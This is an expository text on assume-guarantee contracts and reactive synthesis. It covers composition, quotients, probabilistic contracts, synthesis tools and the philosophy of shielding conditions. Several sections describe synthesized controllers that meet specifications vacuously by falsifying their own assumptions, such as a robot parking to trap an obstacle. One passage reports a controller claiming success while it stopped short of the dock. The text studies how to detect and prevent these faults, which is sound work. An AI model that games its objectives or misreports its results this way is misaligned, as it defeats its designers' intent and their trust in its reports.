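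A contract is consistent if it has at least one valid implementation and compatible if it has at least one valid environment. The contract for the earlier program, which must answer both "true" and "false" when x equals y, is inconsistent unless an assumption rules that case out. A contract that assumes an inflow of at most 5 and at least 6 is incompatible.

The SPEEDS theory also has a stricter version of these tests, which separates the variables a component controls from those its environment controls. Neither side may restrict what the other controls, so an assumption passes only if it allows every possible history of the component's outputs. If the tank controller also runs the inlet pump, the inflow is one of its outputs, and the assumption that the inflow never exceeds 5 fails.

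This test detects an assumption that directly restricts the component it is meant to protect, but it misses a component whose outputs cause the environment to break the assumption. The test only requires that some response to those outputs would keep the assumption true.

### Joining the pump to the tank

Suppose a supplier sells a pump whose contract assumes at most 240 volts and guarantees a flow of at most 5 litres a minute. The tank's owner wants one contract for the pump and the controller together.

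The guarantee of the combination is G₁ ∩ G₂, since both components must keep their promises. The assumption has to ensure two things. The environment together with any valid pump must be a valid environment for the controller, and together with any valid controller it must be a valid environment for the pump. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, trace this principle to Abadi and Lamport. Excluding the traces that violate either condition leaves

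A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The composite assumption is weaker than the conjunction A₁ ∩ A₂ because it also admits every trace on which one of the components breaks its own guarantee. The environment isn't responsible for those traces, so it has to satisfy the two assumptions only on traces that working components can produce. On those traces, each component may already satisfy part of the other's assumption.

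For the pump and tank, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the voltage never exceeds 240, a working pump keeps the inflow to 5 or less, so the controller's assumption holds.
2. If the voltage exceeds 240, the pump's contract no longer limits the flow. The inflow might reach 8, and the controller's assumption would then be false.
3. A condition on the voltage alone must therefore be that it never exceeds 240.

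Under the contract for the whole system, the level stays below 100 if the voltage never exceeds 240. The inflow, an internal variable, no longer appears. To remove such a variable, one requires the assumption to hold for every possible history of that variable, and guarantees only that the remaining variables behave in a way that satisfies the original guarantee for at least one such history.

If the assumptions were simply conjoined, the owner would have to promise both a safe voltage and a safe inflow. After composition, only the voltage assumption remains, because the pump's guarantee ensures a safe inflow.

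If the pump instead guaranteed a constant flow of 7, no condition on the voltage would make the two parts work together. The composite contract would be incompatible, and the owner could see this from the two data sheets before buying anything. If the pump kept its flow low only while the tank's level was low, the formula alone would not be enough to show that the assumption holds, and the step-by-step argument for circular reasoning would still be needed.

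### Several requirements on one part

Different teams often write separate contracts for the same component, for example one for its function and another for its energy use. Suppose the pump has a second contract, which assumes that the water is below 40 degrees and guarantees that the pump draws at most 300 watts. There are two ways to combine the contracts:

- Conjunction has the assumption A₁ ∪ A₂ and the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂. Each promise still applies whenever its own assumption holds.
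- Merging has the assumption A₁ ∩ A₂. Both promises apply when both assumptions hold, and otherwise neither does.

When the voltage is normal but the water is at 45 degrees, the conjunction still requires the pump to limit its flow, whereas the merged contract requires nothing.

The choice between conjunction and merging can matter a great deal for backup systems. In the main example from Benveniste and colleagues, a control unit and a monitoring unit can each develop a fault. One contract covers normal operation and assumes that the control unit is healthy. The other rules out a dangerous output and assumes that the monitoring unit is healthy. Their conjunction assumes only that the two units do not fail together. Merging them would assume that neither fails, so the guarantee against dangerous output would no longer apply once the control unit failed, which is when the monitor is needed.

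When engineers combine viewpoints by conjunction, they get the same result whether they first combine the viewpoints on each part or first compose the parts. With merging, the order can change the result, and Incer and colleagues recommend combining the viewpoints first.

### The contract of a missing part

A manufacturer often has a requirement for the whole system and contracts for most of the parts, and needs to know what to ask of the remaining one. The quotient answers this. If (A, G) is the contract for the whole system and (A₁, G₁) is the contract for the existing parts, the missing part has the contract

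(A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁))

The new part may assume that the outside world meets the system's assumption and that the existing parts meet their guarantees. It must deliver the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing parts' assumptions. This contract, called the quotient, is the most permissive one that completes the system, since every other contract that does so refines it. Íncer Romeo and colleagues published the general formula in 2018. The major survey of the subject had previously listed the quotient as unknown.

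Suppose the tank's owner has the controller and the system requirement, but no pump. Under the quotient formula, the missing part may assume a voltage of at most 240 and a working controller, and must keep the level below 100 and the inflow at 5 or less. A working controller already keeps the level below 100 when the inflow is within that limit, so the missing part only has to limit the inflow, and the quotient recovers the pump's contract.

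This contract still rules out harmless surges, because the formula uses the controller's contract and not its program.

A part built to the quotient relies completely on the other parts. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also give a formula for the opposite extreme, a part that provides as much redundancy as possible and must still work as specified if the existing component fails. For the tank, this might be a pump with its own level switch, which stops the flow if the controller doesn't open the drain.

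In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) tested what happens when a designer receives a requirement that leaves out the assumptions of neighbouring components. Their simulated warehouse robot had to drive 12 metres to a dock and stay at least 40 centimetres from a worker crossing its path. It already had perception, localisation and drive systems, but no controller. All three systems had limits on how fast the robot could turn. For example, perception assumed at most 0.8 radians per second while a person was in view, because the camera image and laser scan would not line up in faster turns.

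Of 384 possible designs, the requirement derived from the quotient admitted 12, and all 12 met the system requirement even when the neighbouring parts performed as badly as their contracts allowed. A requirement that stated only the robot's mission admitted 112 designs, and 88 of them violated the system requirement under the same conditions.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the difference. One of the 88 unsafe designs kept the worker safe in all 30 standard runs. A search then found a difficult setting in which every neighbour still met its contract. In that setting, the same design broke the clearance rule in 6 of 22 runs and came within 14 centimetres of the worker. In a separate test, a controller that turned too fast before docking passed every mission-only check. In all nine live runs it reported success while the robot stood 26 centimetres from the dock.

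A language model chose the designs for the live runs. It also chose a safe design when the researchers gave it the neighbours' limits in ordinary English. That was only one choice, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from stating the limits at all. The quotient makes it harder to forget a limit, and engineers can recompute the quotient when a neighbour's contract changes.

The experiment also showed that the quotient can refer to things the controller cannot observe, such as the worker's true position. The researchers therefore rewrote it in terms of the available signals and added a margin for every error, which made it stricter. In a test with 288 designs, the quotient admitted exactly the 24 safe ones, but the rewritten version admitted only 12. When they allowed perception to be slower, 12 designs were still safe, but the rewritten version admitted none.

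The other difficulty is that it may be impossible for any real device to meet a consistent quotient, because a set of traces can require behaviour that depends on future events. Localisation assumed slow turning during the two seconds before every stop. A controller that turned fast at any other time would have to know two seconds ahead whether it was going to stop. The researchers' controller avoids the problem by never turning faster than 0.8 radians per second.

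### Continuous signals, time and probability

The set operations work the same way whether a trace is a list of steps or a continuous record of voltage and water level. Engineers need a language to describe continuous records, and Damera and colleagues use Signal Temporal Logic, which can express conditions such as "the level stays below 100 litres for the next hour". Composition and quotient combine formulas using only "and", "or" and "not", so the results are formulas in the same language.

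This logic can also measure the margin by which a trace satisfies a condition. If the tank's level peaks at 99.9 litres, the margin is 0.1 litres. A yes-or-no verdict would be the same for that trace and one that peaks at 60 litres.

Real controllers read their sensors at intervals, and something can go wrong between readings, so the robot's requirement covers the smallest clearance up to the next reading. Its scoring program also uses the stricter interpretation of contracts, which holds the tank controller responsible for Monday's overflow despite Friday's surge.

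Physical parts also fail at random, so a supplier may only be able to promise that a guarantee holds with some probability. Such a contract can take two forms, which can give very different results. One gives a probability for the whole implication, "if the inflow stays within its limit, the level stays below 100". If the inflow exceeds its limit on 99 days out of 100, even a controller that does nothing satisfies this implication with a probability of at least 99%. The other form considers only the days on which the assumption holds, so the remaining days don't count as successes.

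Suppose the pump keeps to its limit on 99% of days, and on those days the controller keeps the level below 100 with 99.5% probability. The whole system then succeeds on at least 98.5% of days. This calculation is valid only if the 99.5% figure applies to the inflow patterns this pump produces. If the supplier measured it with a steadier pump, the true figure could be lower.

Tests can support only modest claims of this kind. If N independent runs produce no failure, the probability of failure is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N), with 95% confidence. For the robot's 30 successful runs, this upper limit is 9.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would still apply only to conditions like those tested.

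A probability is a property of a set of traces, so we cannot determine it from a single trace. The same is true of some security properties. Suppose the tank has a public display that must not reveal anything about a secret maintenance code. To check this, we have to compare traces that have different codes but are otherwise alike, and see whether the display changes. If it never does, the system has the property that computer scientists call non-interference.

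A contract made of two sets of traces cannot express non-interference. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) therefore develops hypercontracts, whose assumptions and guarantees are conditions on whole sets of traces. Hypercontracts extend assume-guarantee reasoning to non-interference and the other formal properties used in security and machine learning.

### Checked proofs and computing tools

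*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) uses the proof assistant Coq to check the basic theory. It proves that the set formulas for refinement and conjunction agree with the general definitions in terms of valid implementations and environments. The paper's printed formula for conjunction swaps union and intersection, but the definition in the checked code is correct. This small error shows why such checking helps, because the proof would have failed with the printed formula.

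*Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) explains that the algebra applies to any language that has "and", "or" and "not" and in which every statement is either true or false. Computing with it is harder, because a tool must remove internal variables and return something an engineer can read. Pacti, an open-source program, does this for contracts made of true-or-false statements or linear inequalities. Its quotient is not always exact, but *Pacti* (2023) proves that it always refines the exact quotient and is therefore safe to use.

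Those contracts could not refer to time. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) extended Pacti to contracts with conditions that hold at the start, at all times, or infinitely often. Earlier tools for temporal contracts, such as OCRA and AGREE, mainly check contracts a designer has already written, whereas the extended Pacti can compute the contract of a combined system or a missing part.

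Removing a variable from a condition about time can produce a different kind of condition. For example, a condition might require that if p is true infinitely often, then p and s are true together infinitely often. This holds for every behavior of p only if s eventually becomes true and stays true, which none of the three kinds of condition can express. Pacti therefore returns a conservative approximation, so a composite contract may guarantee less than the exact one, and a quotient may require more.

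In 16,000 checks on small random problems, Narter and colleagues found no unsafe answer. On the nontrivial problems, the method that strengthens conditions gave the exact answer 35% of the time, and the method that weakens them 79%. Running time rises steeply with the number of variables to remove. In one family of problems, removing two variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes.

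### A valid environment on paper

Once an assumption is part of a contract, an engineer can compare it with a supplier's guarantee, calculate which part of it remains after composition and assign that part to someone. Benveniste and colleagues consider this division of responsibility the central purpose of contracts between manufacturers and suppliers. They report that contracts substantially improved requirements according to the industrial partners in SPEEDS, who were judging a project they took part in.

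The robot project makes this assignment in detail. Its requirements are written in SysML v2, a standard modelling language in which a requirement already has the form of an assumption and a guarantee. Each requirement is linked to the part that must satisfy it and to the evidence that the part does so. If localisation fails after the controller has turned too fast, the scoring program attributes the failure to the controller.

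None of this establishes that the remaining assumption is true, because compatibility means only that some valid environment exists. The assumption that the voltage never exceeds 240 passes the compatibility check because such power supplies are possible, even if the supply at this site sometimes reaches 250. Someone still has to measure the supply voltage. When Damera and colleagues checked the robot's existing parts against their contracts, they had to change four of the limits and repair one of the parts.

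The main example from Narter and colleagues, an automatic braking system, shows how far a valid environment can be from a realistic one. When there is no hazard warning, a supervisor program commands a speed in metres per second between a tenth and a fifth of the distance to the obstacle in metres. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 metres per second. Hazard warnings start at 15 metres, so at 17 metres there is no warning and the supervisor can command as little as 1.7 metres per second, which breaks the vehicle's assumption.

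This conflict isn't written in either contract, but Pacti finds it in under a second. It adds to the combined contract the condition that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever there is no warning. Since there is never a warning beyond 15 metres, the system now assumes that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away.

Some environments satisfy this condition, such as one where the car ahead always stays 25 metres away, but a parked car does not. At 20 metres, the contracts limit the approaching car to 4.5 metres per second, so one second later it is still at least 15.5 metres from the parked car and inside the forbidden band. The numbers are illustrative, and a designer who read the new condition could change them. But the contracts treat the distance as controlled only by the environment, so the calculation cannot show that the car makes its own assumption false by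 driving forward.

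## When a component can make its own assumptions false

The car in Narter and colleagues' braking example breaks its own assumption by accident, because two sets of numbers are inconsistent. Programs that construct controllers automatically can produce the same fault much more directly. Any controller that makes its assumption false satisfies its contract vacuously, so a program searching for a controller that satisfies the contract may well return one of these.

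*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a component that can make its own assumptions false to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification. Researchers treat it as a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs, then the controller sees them and chooses the outputs. The game never ends, and the record of the moves is called a trace. The controller wins if the trace satisfies the specification.

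A strategy is a rule that gives the controller's next output for every possible history. A strategy that wins whatever the environment does is a correct program, and the synthesis tool searches for one. If none exists, the specification is unrealizable. Treating the environment as an opponent is a way to cover every case and doesn't imply that the environment has goals.

The usual winning condition is that the assumption implies the guarantee. The controller can therefore win either by delivering the guarantee or by making the assumption fail, and both count equally.

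### A robot that parks in the way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, illustrate this with a maze of six cells in two rows of three. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so the rows connect only through the two middle cells. A robot starts in the lower right cell and has to keep visiting both the upper left and lower right cells forever. A moving obstacle starts in the lower left cell. Each can move one cell at a time into an empty cell, and the obstacle moves first.

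If the obstacle stopped in a middle cell for good, the robot could not do its job. The designer therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot, which has to visit the lower left and upper right cells infinitely often. It must then keep clearing the middle. Under this assumption a sensible strategy exists:

1. The robot waits in the lower right cell until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
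2. It moves to the lower middle cell and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. It goes up through the middle and across to the upper left.
4. It returns in the same way once the obstacle has gone back down.

The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy, in which the robot waits until the obstacle is in the upper row, then moves to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that cell again, so the assumption is false and the contract requires nothing more of the robot. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage and traps the obstacle in its corner. In both cases the robot never reaches the upper left cell, but the strategy still satisfies the specification.

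### Four goals for a controller

The usual definition of correctness leaves out much of what a designer wants. Bloem and colleagues list four goals:

- Be correct: deliver the guarantee whenever the assumption holds.
- Don't be lazy: deliver as much of the guarantee as possible even when the assumption fails.
- Never give up: if no strategy can force success, use one that can still succeed when the environment is helpful.
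- Cooperate: let the environment meet its assumptions, or help it to.

Their example for the second and third goals is a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a controller that stops serving any planes still satisfies the implication. Most people would prefer one that responds a little more slowly or turns away the extra plane. The controller might be able to handle many more than 100 planes if they don't all signal an emergency at the same time, so it should keep trying to serve them even though it can't guarantee success in the worst case.

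Ordinary synthesis achieves only the first goal. The following table gives the scores that Bloem and colleagues assign to the four possible outcomes under ordinary synthesis and under a cooperative version. The scores only rank the outcomes by preference.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Ordinary score | Cooperative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 1 | 1 |
| fails | holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| holds | fails | 0 | 0.25 |
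| fails | fails | 1 | 0 |

The parked robot produces the outcome in the last row. Ordinary synthesis counts that outcome as fully correct, although it is the worst of the four for anyone who wants both robots to finish their work.

### GR(1) and its stricter implication

Slugs works with a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. The usual language for stating conditions about time is linear temporal logic, in which G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "in the next step". Synthesis from the full logic can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, which long discouraged people from using it. GR(1) allows only conditions on the starting state, conditions that every step must satisfy, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The last kind has the form GF p, since "always eventually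 p" means that p keeps recurring. The central part of a GR(1) specification is

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

where the p's are assumptions and the q's are guarantees. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, solve such a game with effort proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states. Doubling the states makes the problem about four times harder. They used the method on an industrial circuit that decides which device may use a shared bus.

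GR(1) synthesis also interprets the implication more strictly. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, much as in Abadi and Lamport's contracts. The same paper has an example with two signals, x for the environment and y for the controller:

- The environment should keep x on, and x and y should be equal infinitely often.
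- The controller should keep y equal to x, and y should be off infinitely often.

If x stays on, the controller cannot do both of its tasks. It can still satisfy the plain implication by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its safety guarantee at once, but it also prevents x and y from ever being equal while x is on, so the assumption fails. The stricter reading rules this out because the controller breaks a safety guarantee while the environment has kept its safety condition. The tool reports that no controller exists, and the designer learns that the specification has a fault.

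Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues use requests and grants to show where this protection ends. Let r be a request from the environment and g a grant from the controller. Their first specification is

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The symbol W means that the condition before it holds until the condition after it does, or forever if the second never holds. The environment should make infinitely many requests, but after each one it must wait for a grant before making another. The controller should grant each request in the next step.

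Suppose the controller never grants anything. After one request the environment has to wait forever, so it cannot make infinitely many requests, and the plain implication is true. The controller fails the stricter implication because the missing grant violates a safety guarantee one step after the first request.

If the guarantee is instead G(r → F g), every request must eventually receive a grant. This is a liveness property, so the controller does not violate it at any particular moment. A controller that never grants anything therefore satisfies even the stricter implication. The same is true of the parked robot, because its tasks and the obstacle's are all liveness conditions.

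A component can also prevent a safety assumption and a liveness assumption from both holding, even if each seems reasonable alone. In *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) describe a door that is assumed never to open while a robot stands just inside it, and to be open infinitely often. The robot can falsify this pair of assumptions by standing just inside the closed door forever.

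### Assumptions the environment can keep

One remedy is to accept only assumptions that the controller cannot falsify. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) require the environment to have a strategy that satisfies the assumption whatever the controller does. In one of their examples, the controller has to keep an output on until an input arrives. No controller can ensure this, since the input may never arrive. Assuming that the input eventually arrives makes the specification realizable. Assuming that the output is eventually on also makes it realizable, but only because the controller can falsify that assumption by leaving the output off forever.

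In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2018) calls an assumption ensurable if, after every history that has not already ruled it out, the environment can make it true whatever the controller does. For the specifications used in synthesis, Brenguier proves that an assumption is ensurable exactly when the controller can never force it to fail after such a history. The proof uses the fact that one player always has a winning strategy in these games, so if the environment cannot make the assumption true, the controller can make it false.

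Jackson wanted domain knowledge to hold regardless of what the machine does, and ensurability formalizes part of that requirement. An ensurable assumption may still be false, because an environment that can satisfy it may not do so.

A tool can also look for a suitable assumption when a specification is unrealizable. Ideally it would return the weakest one, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that there may not be a single weakest one. Suppose a controller must either keep an output on until input 1 arrives or keep it off until input 2 arrives. Assuming that input 1 will eventually arrive is enough, and so is assuming that input 2 will. Assuming only that one of them will arrive is not enough, because the controller has to choose between on and off before it knows which.

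Researchers had thought that there was a unique smallest assumption among safety assumptions that do not restrict the controller, but Brenguier found a counterexample. The controller chooses one of two outputs, and the environment has to give the matching reply. Because the controller can always choose the same output, it is enough to assume that the environment replies correctly to that one. Either output would do, so there are two such assumptions and no reason to prefer one over the other. Brenguier also shows that a specification can have infinitely many optimal ensurable assumptions.

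The time needed to compute an assumption depends on its kind. Chatterjee and colleagues can compute safety assumptions in polynomial time, but finding the smallest set of liveness conditions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They instead look for a set from which no condition can be dropped, which they can find in polynomial time for the simpler types of specification. Brenguier's algorithm for an optimal ensurable assumption takes exponential time.

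Adding assumptions until a controller exists also creates a less mathematical problem. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible rather than because they describe the real environment.

### Checking a specification before using it

*Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) gives a test for existing assumptions. The test replaces the controller's goal with "false", which no trace can satisfy. If the controller can still win from some state of the environment, it must do so by falsifying the assumption. If it cannot win from any state, the assumption is compatible with the environment, and every controller that solves the original problem will leave the assumption achievable.

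The researchers' own example fails the test. A robot arm carries two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press. It must keep finishing both types, assuming raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let each finished product return as a raw one. An arm that does nothing therefore cuts off its own supply. This makes the assumption false, so a controller that leaves the arm idle counts as correct.

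They suggest assuming instead that whenever the arm puts a product on the out tray, that product eventually reappears on the in tray. The environment can satisfy this assumption whatever the arm does, because it has to act only after the arm has put a product on the out tray. The same change works for the requests and grants. If the environment has to make a first request and then another after each grant, a controller that never grants anything leaves the assumption true and violates its own guarantee.

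A specification that passes such a test is called well-separated, meaning that the controller can never force the environment to break its assumptions. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, built a similar check into slugs. The check adds an impossible guarantee, "false infinitely often", and lists the positions from which the controller still wins. Researchers can use such checks to count how many existing specifications are not well-separated.

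Ehlers and Raman give an example in which one robot can trap another in the top row of a small workspace, violating the specification's assumption that the second robot eventually moves away when the two are side by side. They weakened the assumption so that it also counts as satisfied in the top row. The specification was still realizable, and the first robot could no longer force a violation of the assumption from any position.

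A specification can fail the compatibility test because of a few states that a sensible controller would never exploit. Rewriting the assumption for each such state is tedious, and Ehlers and colleagues argue that listing all these exceptions by hand would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

### Controllers that leave the environment a way to succeed

The other approach is to keep the assumption and place an extra requirement on the controller. Majumdar and colleagues require it to be non-conflicting: at every point in every play, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. If L is the set of traces the controller allows, A is the set that satisfies the assumptions and pfx gives all the finite beginnings of a set of traces, the requirement is

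pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A)

Every finite prefix of a play can then be extended to a play in which the environment meets its assumptions. The controller must still satisfy the original implication, so it delivers the guarantee in that play too. The parked robot fails this test once it has parked permanently.

A single trace is not enough to check the requirement. Suppose two controllers never receive a request and never send a grant. The first would have granted any request, and the second would have ignored them all. Their traces are identical, but only the first controller leaves the environment able to make infinitely many requests. Like the non-interference property of the tank's public display, the requirement is a condition on the whole set of traces. Majumdar and colleagues therefore cannot translate it into another GR(1) specification and need a new algorithm.

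The standard GR(1) algorithm has three nested loops, each of which revises a set of positions until the set stops changing (a "fixed point"). The outer loop removes positions from which the controller cannot win. The middle loop collects positions from which it can get closer to its next goal. The inner loop finds waiting zones, where the controller can stay until an assumed environment event occurs.

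Ehlers and colleagues trace one cause of uncooperative controllers to the algorithm's inner loop, which does not distinguish between a robot that waits for a door to open and one whose position keeps the door shut. A second cause is that a position in which the environment has no legal move counts as an immediate win for the controller. The algorithm finds such positions early and prioritizes moves it finds early, so the resulting controller may head for them instead of its goal.

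The modified algorithm first deletes every controller move that would leave the environment with no legal move. It then requires a way out of each waiting zone towards the controller's goal, and a path from every winning position to each event the environment is assumed to produce. The algorithm covers both safety and liveness assumptions.

The algorithm from Majumdar and colleagues has a fourth nested loop, but its running time is still quadratic in the number of states. With d alternating loops and n states, the time grows at most as n^⌈d/2⌉, so the exponent is 2 for both three and four loops.

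The algorithm by Ehlers and colleagues has the same growth rate as the standard one but ran slower in their tests. On a workspace of 15 by 8 cells, it took 1.2 seconds to decide whether a controller existed, compared with 0.7 seconds for the standard algorithm. On a maze of 32 by 32 cells with about two million game positions, it took 454.5 seconds compared with 24.5. That is nearly nineteen times as long, but still practical for a calculation done once before the robot starts.

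No non-conflicting controller exists if the environment can reach a position where it has no legal move and the controller cannot prevent this. In that case, Ehlers and colleagues suggest using an ordinary controller and switching to a cooperative one if play reaches a position that allows it.

### Degrees of cooperation

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) gives a finer scale. A controller may be able to ensure that the assumption or the guarantee holds, or only that it can still hold. The paper combines such conditions into 128 descriptions, which reduce to 15 with distinct meanings, one of them trivial.

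The paper illustrates the levels with an IT provider whose customer's computer has broken. The provider must eventually either deliver a new computer or repair the old one and bring some free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way eventually clears and that a technician who can get there and keeps working will eventually succeed. The provider can satisfy the contract by blocking the road forever and doing nothing else, because this makes the first assumption false. A better provider leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies. An even better one also leaves the road open but delivers new computers, which fulfils the guarantee without relying on the assumptions.

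Some levels cannot be ranked against each other. One provider might deliver new computers but block the road, while another relies on repairs and leaves the road open. In this simplified model, deliveries do not need a clear road. The first provider favours the guarantee and the second favours the assumptions, so a designer has to choose between them. The method accepts specifications in full temporal logic and takes doubly exponential time, as is usual for such specifications. A controller can move to a higher level if the environment's behaviour makes one available.

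Other methods require different kinds of cooperation. Obliging games also require the controller to leave the environment able to succeed, but the controller has to meet its own goal even if the environment doesn't, so these games are harder to win. Assume-guarantee synthesis constructs two processes together and ensures that each still works if the other is replaced by any version that meets its own specification.

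### Best-effort controllers

Best-effort synthesis looks for an admissible strategy, meaning one that no other strategy dominates, rather than one that always wins. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. Suppose a controller succeeds if, infinitely often, its output is on and the environment's input comes on in the next step. The controller cannot force the input to come on, but switching its output on as often as possible is better than leaving it off.

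If the goal is the implication, the parked robot wins every play, so no strategy dominates it and the problem remains. If the goal is the guarantee alone, the parked robot fails against every possible obstacle, so any strategy that keeps getting through the maze against at least one of them dominates it.

Brenguier proves that admissible strategies correspond exactly to optimal ensurable assumptions. A designer can therefore start from the guarantee alone, choose an admissible strategy, and derive the weakest assumption under which that strategy works. The controller cannot falsify this assumption, and no weaker ensurable assumption would be enough for any strategy. According to Bloem and colleagues, Damm and Finkbeiner showed that finding a best-effort strategy for a single controller takes the same worst-case time as ordinary synthesis.

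Assume-admissible synthesis applies the idea to the environment too. It gives the environment its own goals and assumes that the environment plays an admissible strategy for them. Majumdar and colleagues point out that this assumption is stronger than theirs, which is only that the environment will meet its liveness conditions if nothing prevents it. Assume-admissible synthesis also involves solving two synthesis problems instead of one.

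Recent work puts more weight on what the environment actually does. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) compares strategies by the sets of environments against which they succeed, and applies this to goals arranged in tiers. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) calls strategies "graceful" if they always leave the environment able to meet all its assumptions, but objects that they offer no robust solution when the environment meets only some of them. Its method prepares one strategy for every subset of the assumptions, then watches the environment and combines strategies to suit its behavior. Ten assumptions would mean 1,024 subsets, but the paper argues that keeping one strategy per subset is feasible, whereas computing one for every possible environment is not.

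### The tank with a supply valve

Suppose the tank's controller can operate the supply valve as well as the drain. Fully open, the valve passes 8 litres a minute, the most the water main can deliver. The contract still guarantees that the level stays below 100 if the inflow never exceeds 5.

This controller, like one that runs the inlet pump, can cause a surge and then ignore the tank. Neither the plain implication nor the stricter contract counts the overflow as a violation.

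In the game, the inflow must equal the valve setting and be at most 5. If the controller sets the valve to 8, the environment has no legal move and the controller wins. Ehlers and colleagues' method deletes such moves, leaving only controllers that never open the valve beyond 5.

The first repair adds that restriction to the contract by moving "the inflow is at most 5" from the assumption to the guarantee. The designer now assumes only that the valve passes no more than its setting, that no other water enters, and that the drain and sensor work as before. The controller has to keep the inflow at 5 or less and the level below 100. The old calculation still applies, with a threshold of 90 litres and a drain that removes 6 litres a minute. If the controller opens the valve to 8, it violates its guarantee, and a flow meter can detect this within the minute.

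This repair needs no new equipment, but the controller can never use the full flow, even to fill an empty tank. The proof also fails if the valve sticks open.

The second repair assumes only that the main delivers at most 8 litres a minute. When the drain opens, the level is below the threshold plus two minutes' inflow, so the threshold must be 100 − 16 = 84 litres. In the worst case, the readings are 83.9, 91.9 and 99.9, and then the drain opens. With the old drain, the level would still rise by 2 litres a minute and the tank would overflow within a minute. A drain that removes 9 litres a minute lowers the level. With that drain and a starting level below 84, the level stays below 100 however the controller sets the valve, even if the valve sticks fully open.

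The owner pays for a larger drain, which starts to empty the tank 6 litres sooner. The proof then no longer depends on the valve working or on how the controller uses it, but it still depends on the controller opening the drain. The extra expense might be worth it for a tank above someone's living room.

### What the model has to include

All these methods start from a model of the moves available to each player. When they show that the controller cannot make an assumption false, the result covers only the moves in the model.

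The IT provider's written contract does not mention that the provider can block the road. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer added this possibility to the model. Without it, the provider could not affect the traffic, and the assumption that every blockade eventually clears would look ensurable. The synthesis tool could not find an uncooperative strategy that blocks the road, so a test of the contract would not reveal the problem.

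The same thing could happen with the second repair to the tank. A valve that closes suddenly sends a pressure wave back through the pipe. If enough of these waves damaged the regulator that limits the main to 8 litres a minute, the controller could make its new assumption false by repeatedly slamming the valve shut. A model that contains only flows, levels and valve settings leaves out this possibility. The designer could add the pressure and the regulator to the model, but only if someone thought of them.

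People are even harder to model. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to those the pilot applies. It can keep the flight smooth only if the pilot's inputs are well behaved, but those inputs depend partly on the forces the stabiliser has just added. To find out whether the stabiliser can cause the pilot to break this assumption, a designer would need to model how pilots react to what they feel through the controls.

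## Arguments over whether the conditions can ever be fully listed

A designer who models only flows, levels and valve settings will miss a pressure wave that damages a regulator. The designer could add pressure, and then whatever else comes to mind, until the list of conditions is complete. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s over whether anyone could complete such a list for a law of nature, and much of that argument applies to contracts.

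### Regularities that need a shield

Cartwright (1999) argues in *The Dappled World* that a regularity appears only where a "nomological machine" produces it. This reverses the familiar view that laws of nature are basic and particular events follow from them. The chapter *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* defines such a machine as a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when it operates repeatedly in a stable enough environment. The arrangement matters as much as the parts, since a paper bag full of loose resistors and capacitors will not conduct a current.

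Her main example is Kepler's law that a planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The parts are the sun, with mass M, and the planet, with mass m, a distance r apart. The relevant capacity is their gravitational attraction, whose strength is GMm/r², where G is a constant. The machine also needs a shield, meaning that no other massive body is present and nothing else disturbs the motion. With more planets, the orbits typically deviate from perfect ellipses.

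Uranus did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. Their law of gravitation was good enough, but their description of the planet's surroundings left out Neptune. Cartwright treats the discovery of Neptune as a correction to the shielding conditions. In contract terms, the astronomers had relied on a false assumption and learned of it when their prediction failed.

The tank and its controller fit her definition well. The assumption describes the shield, and the guarantee describes the regularity behind it.

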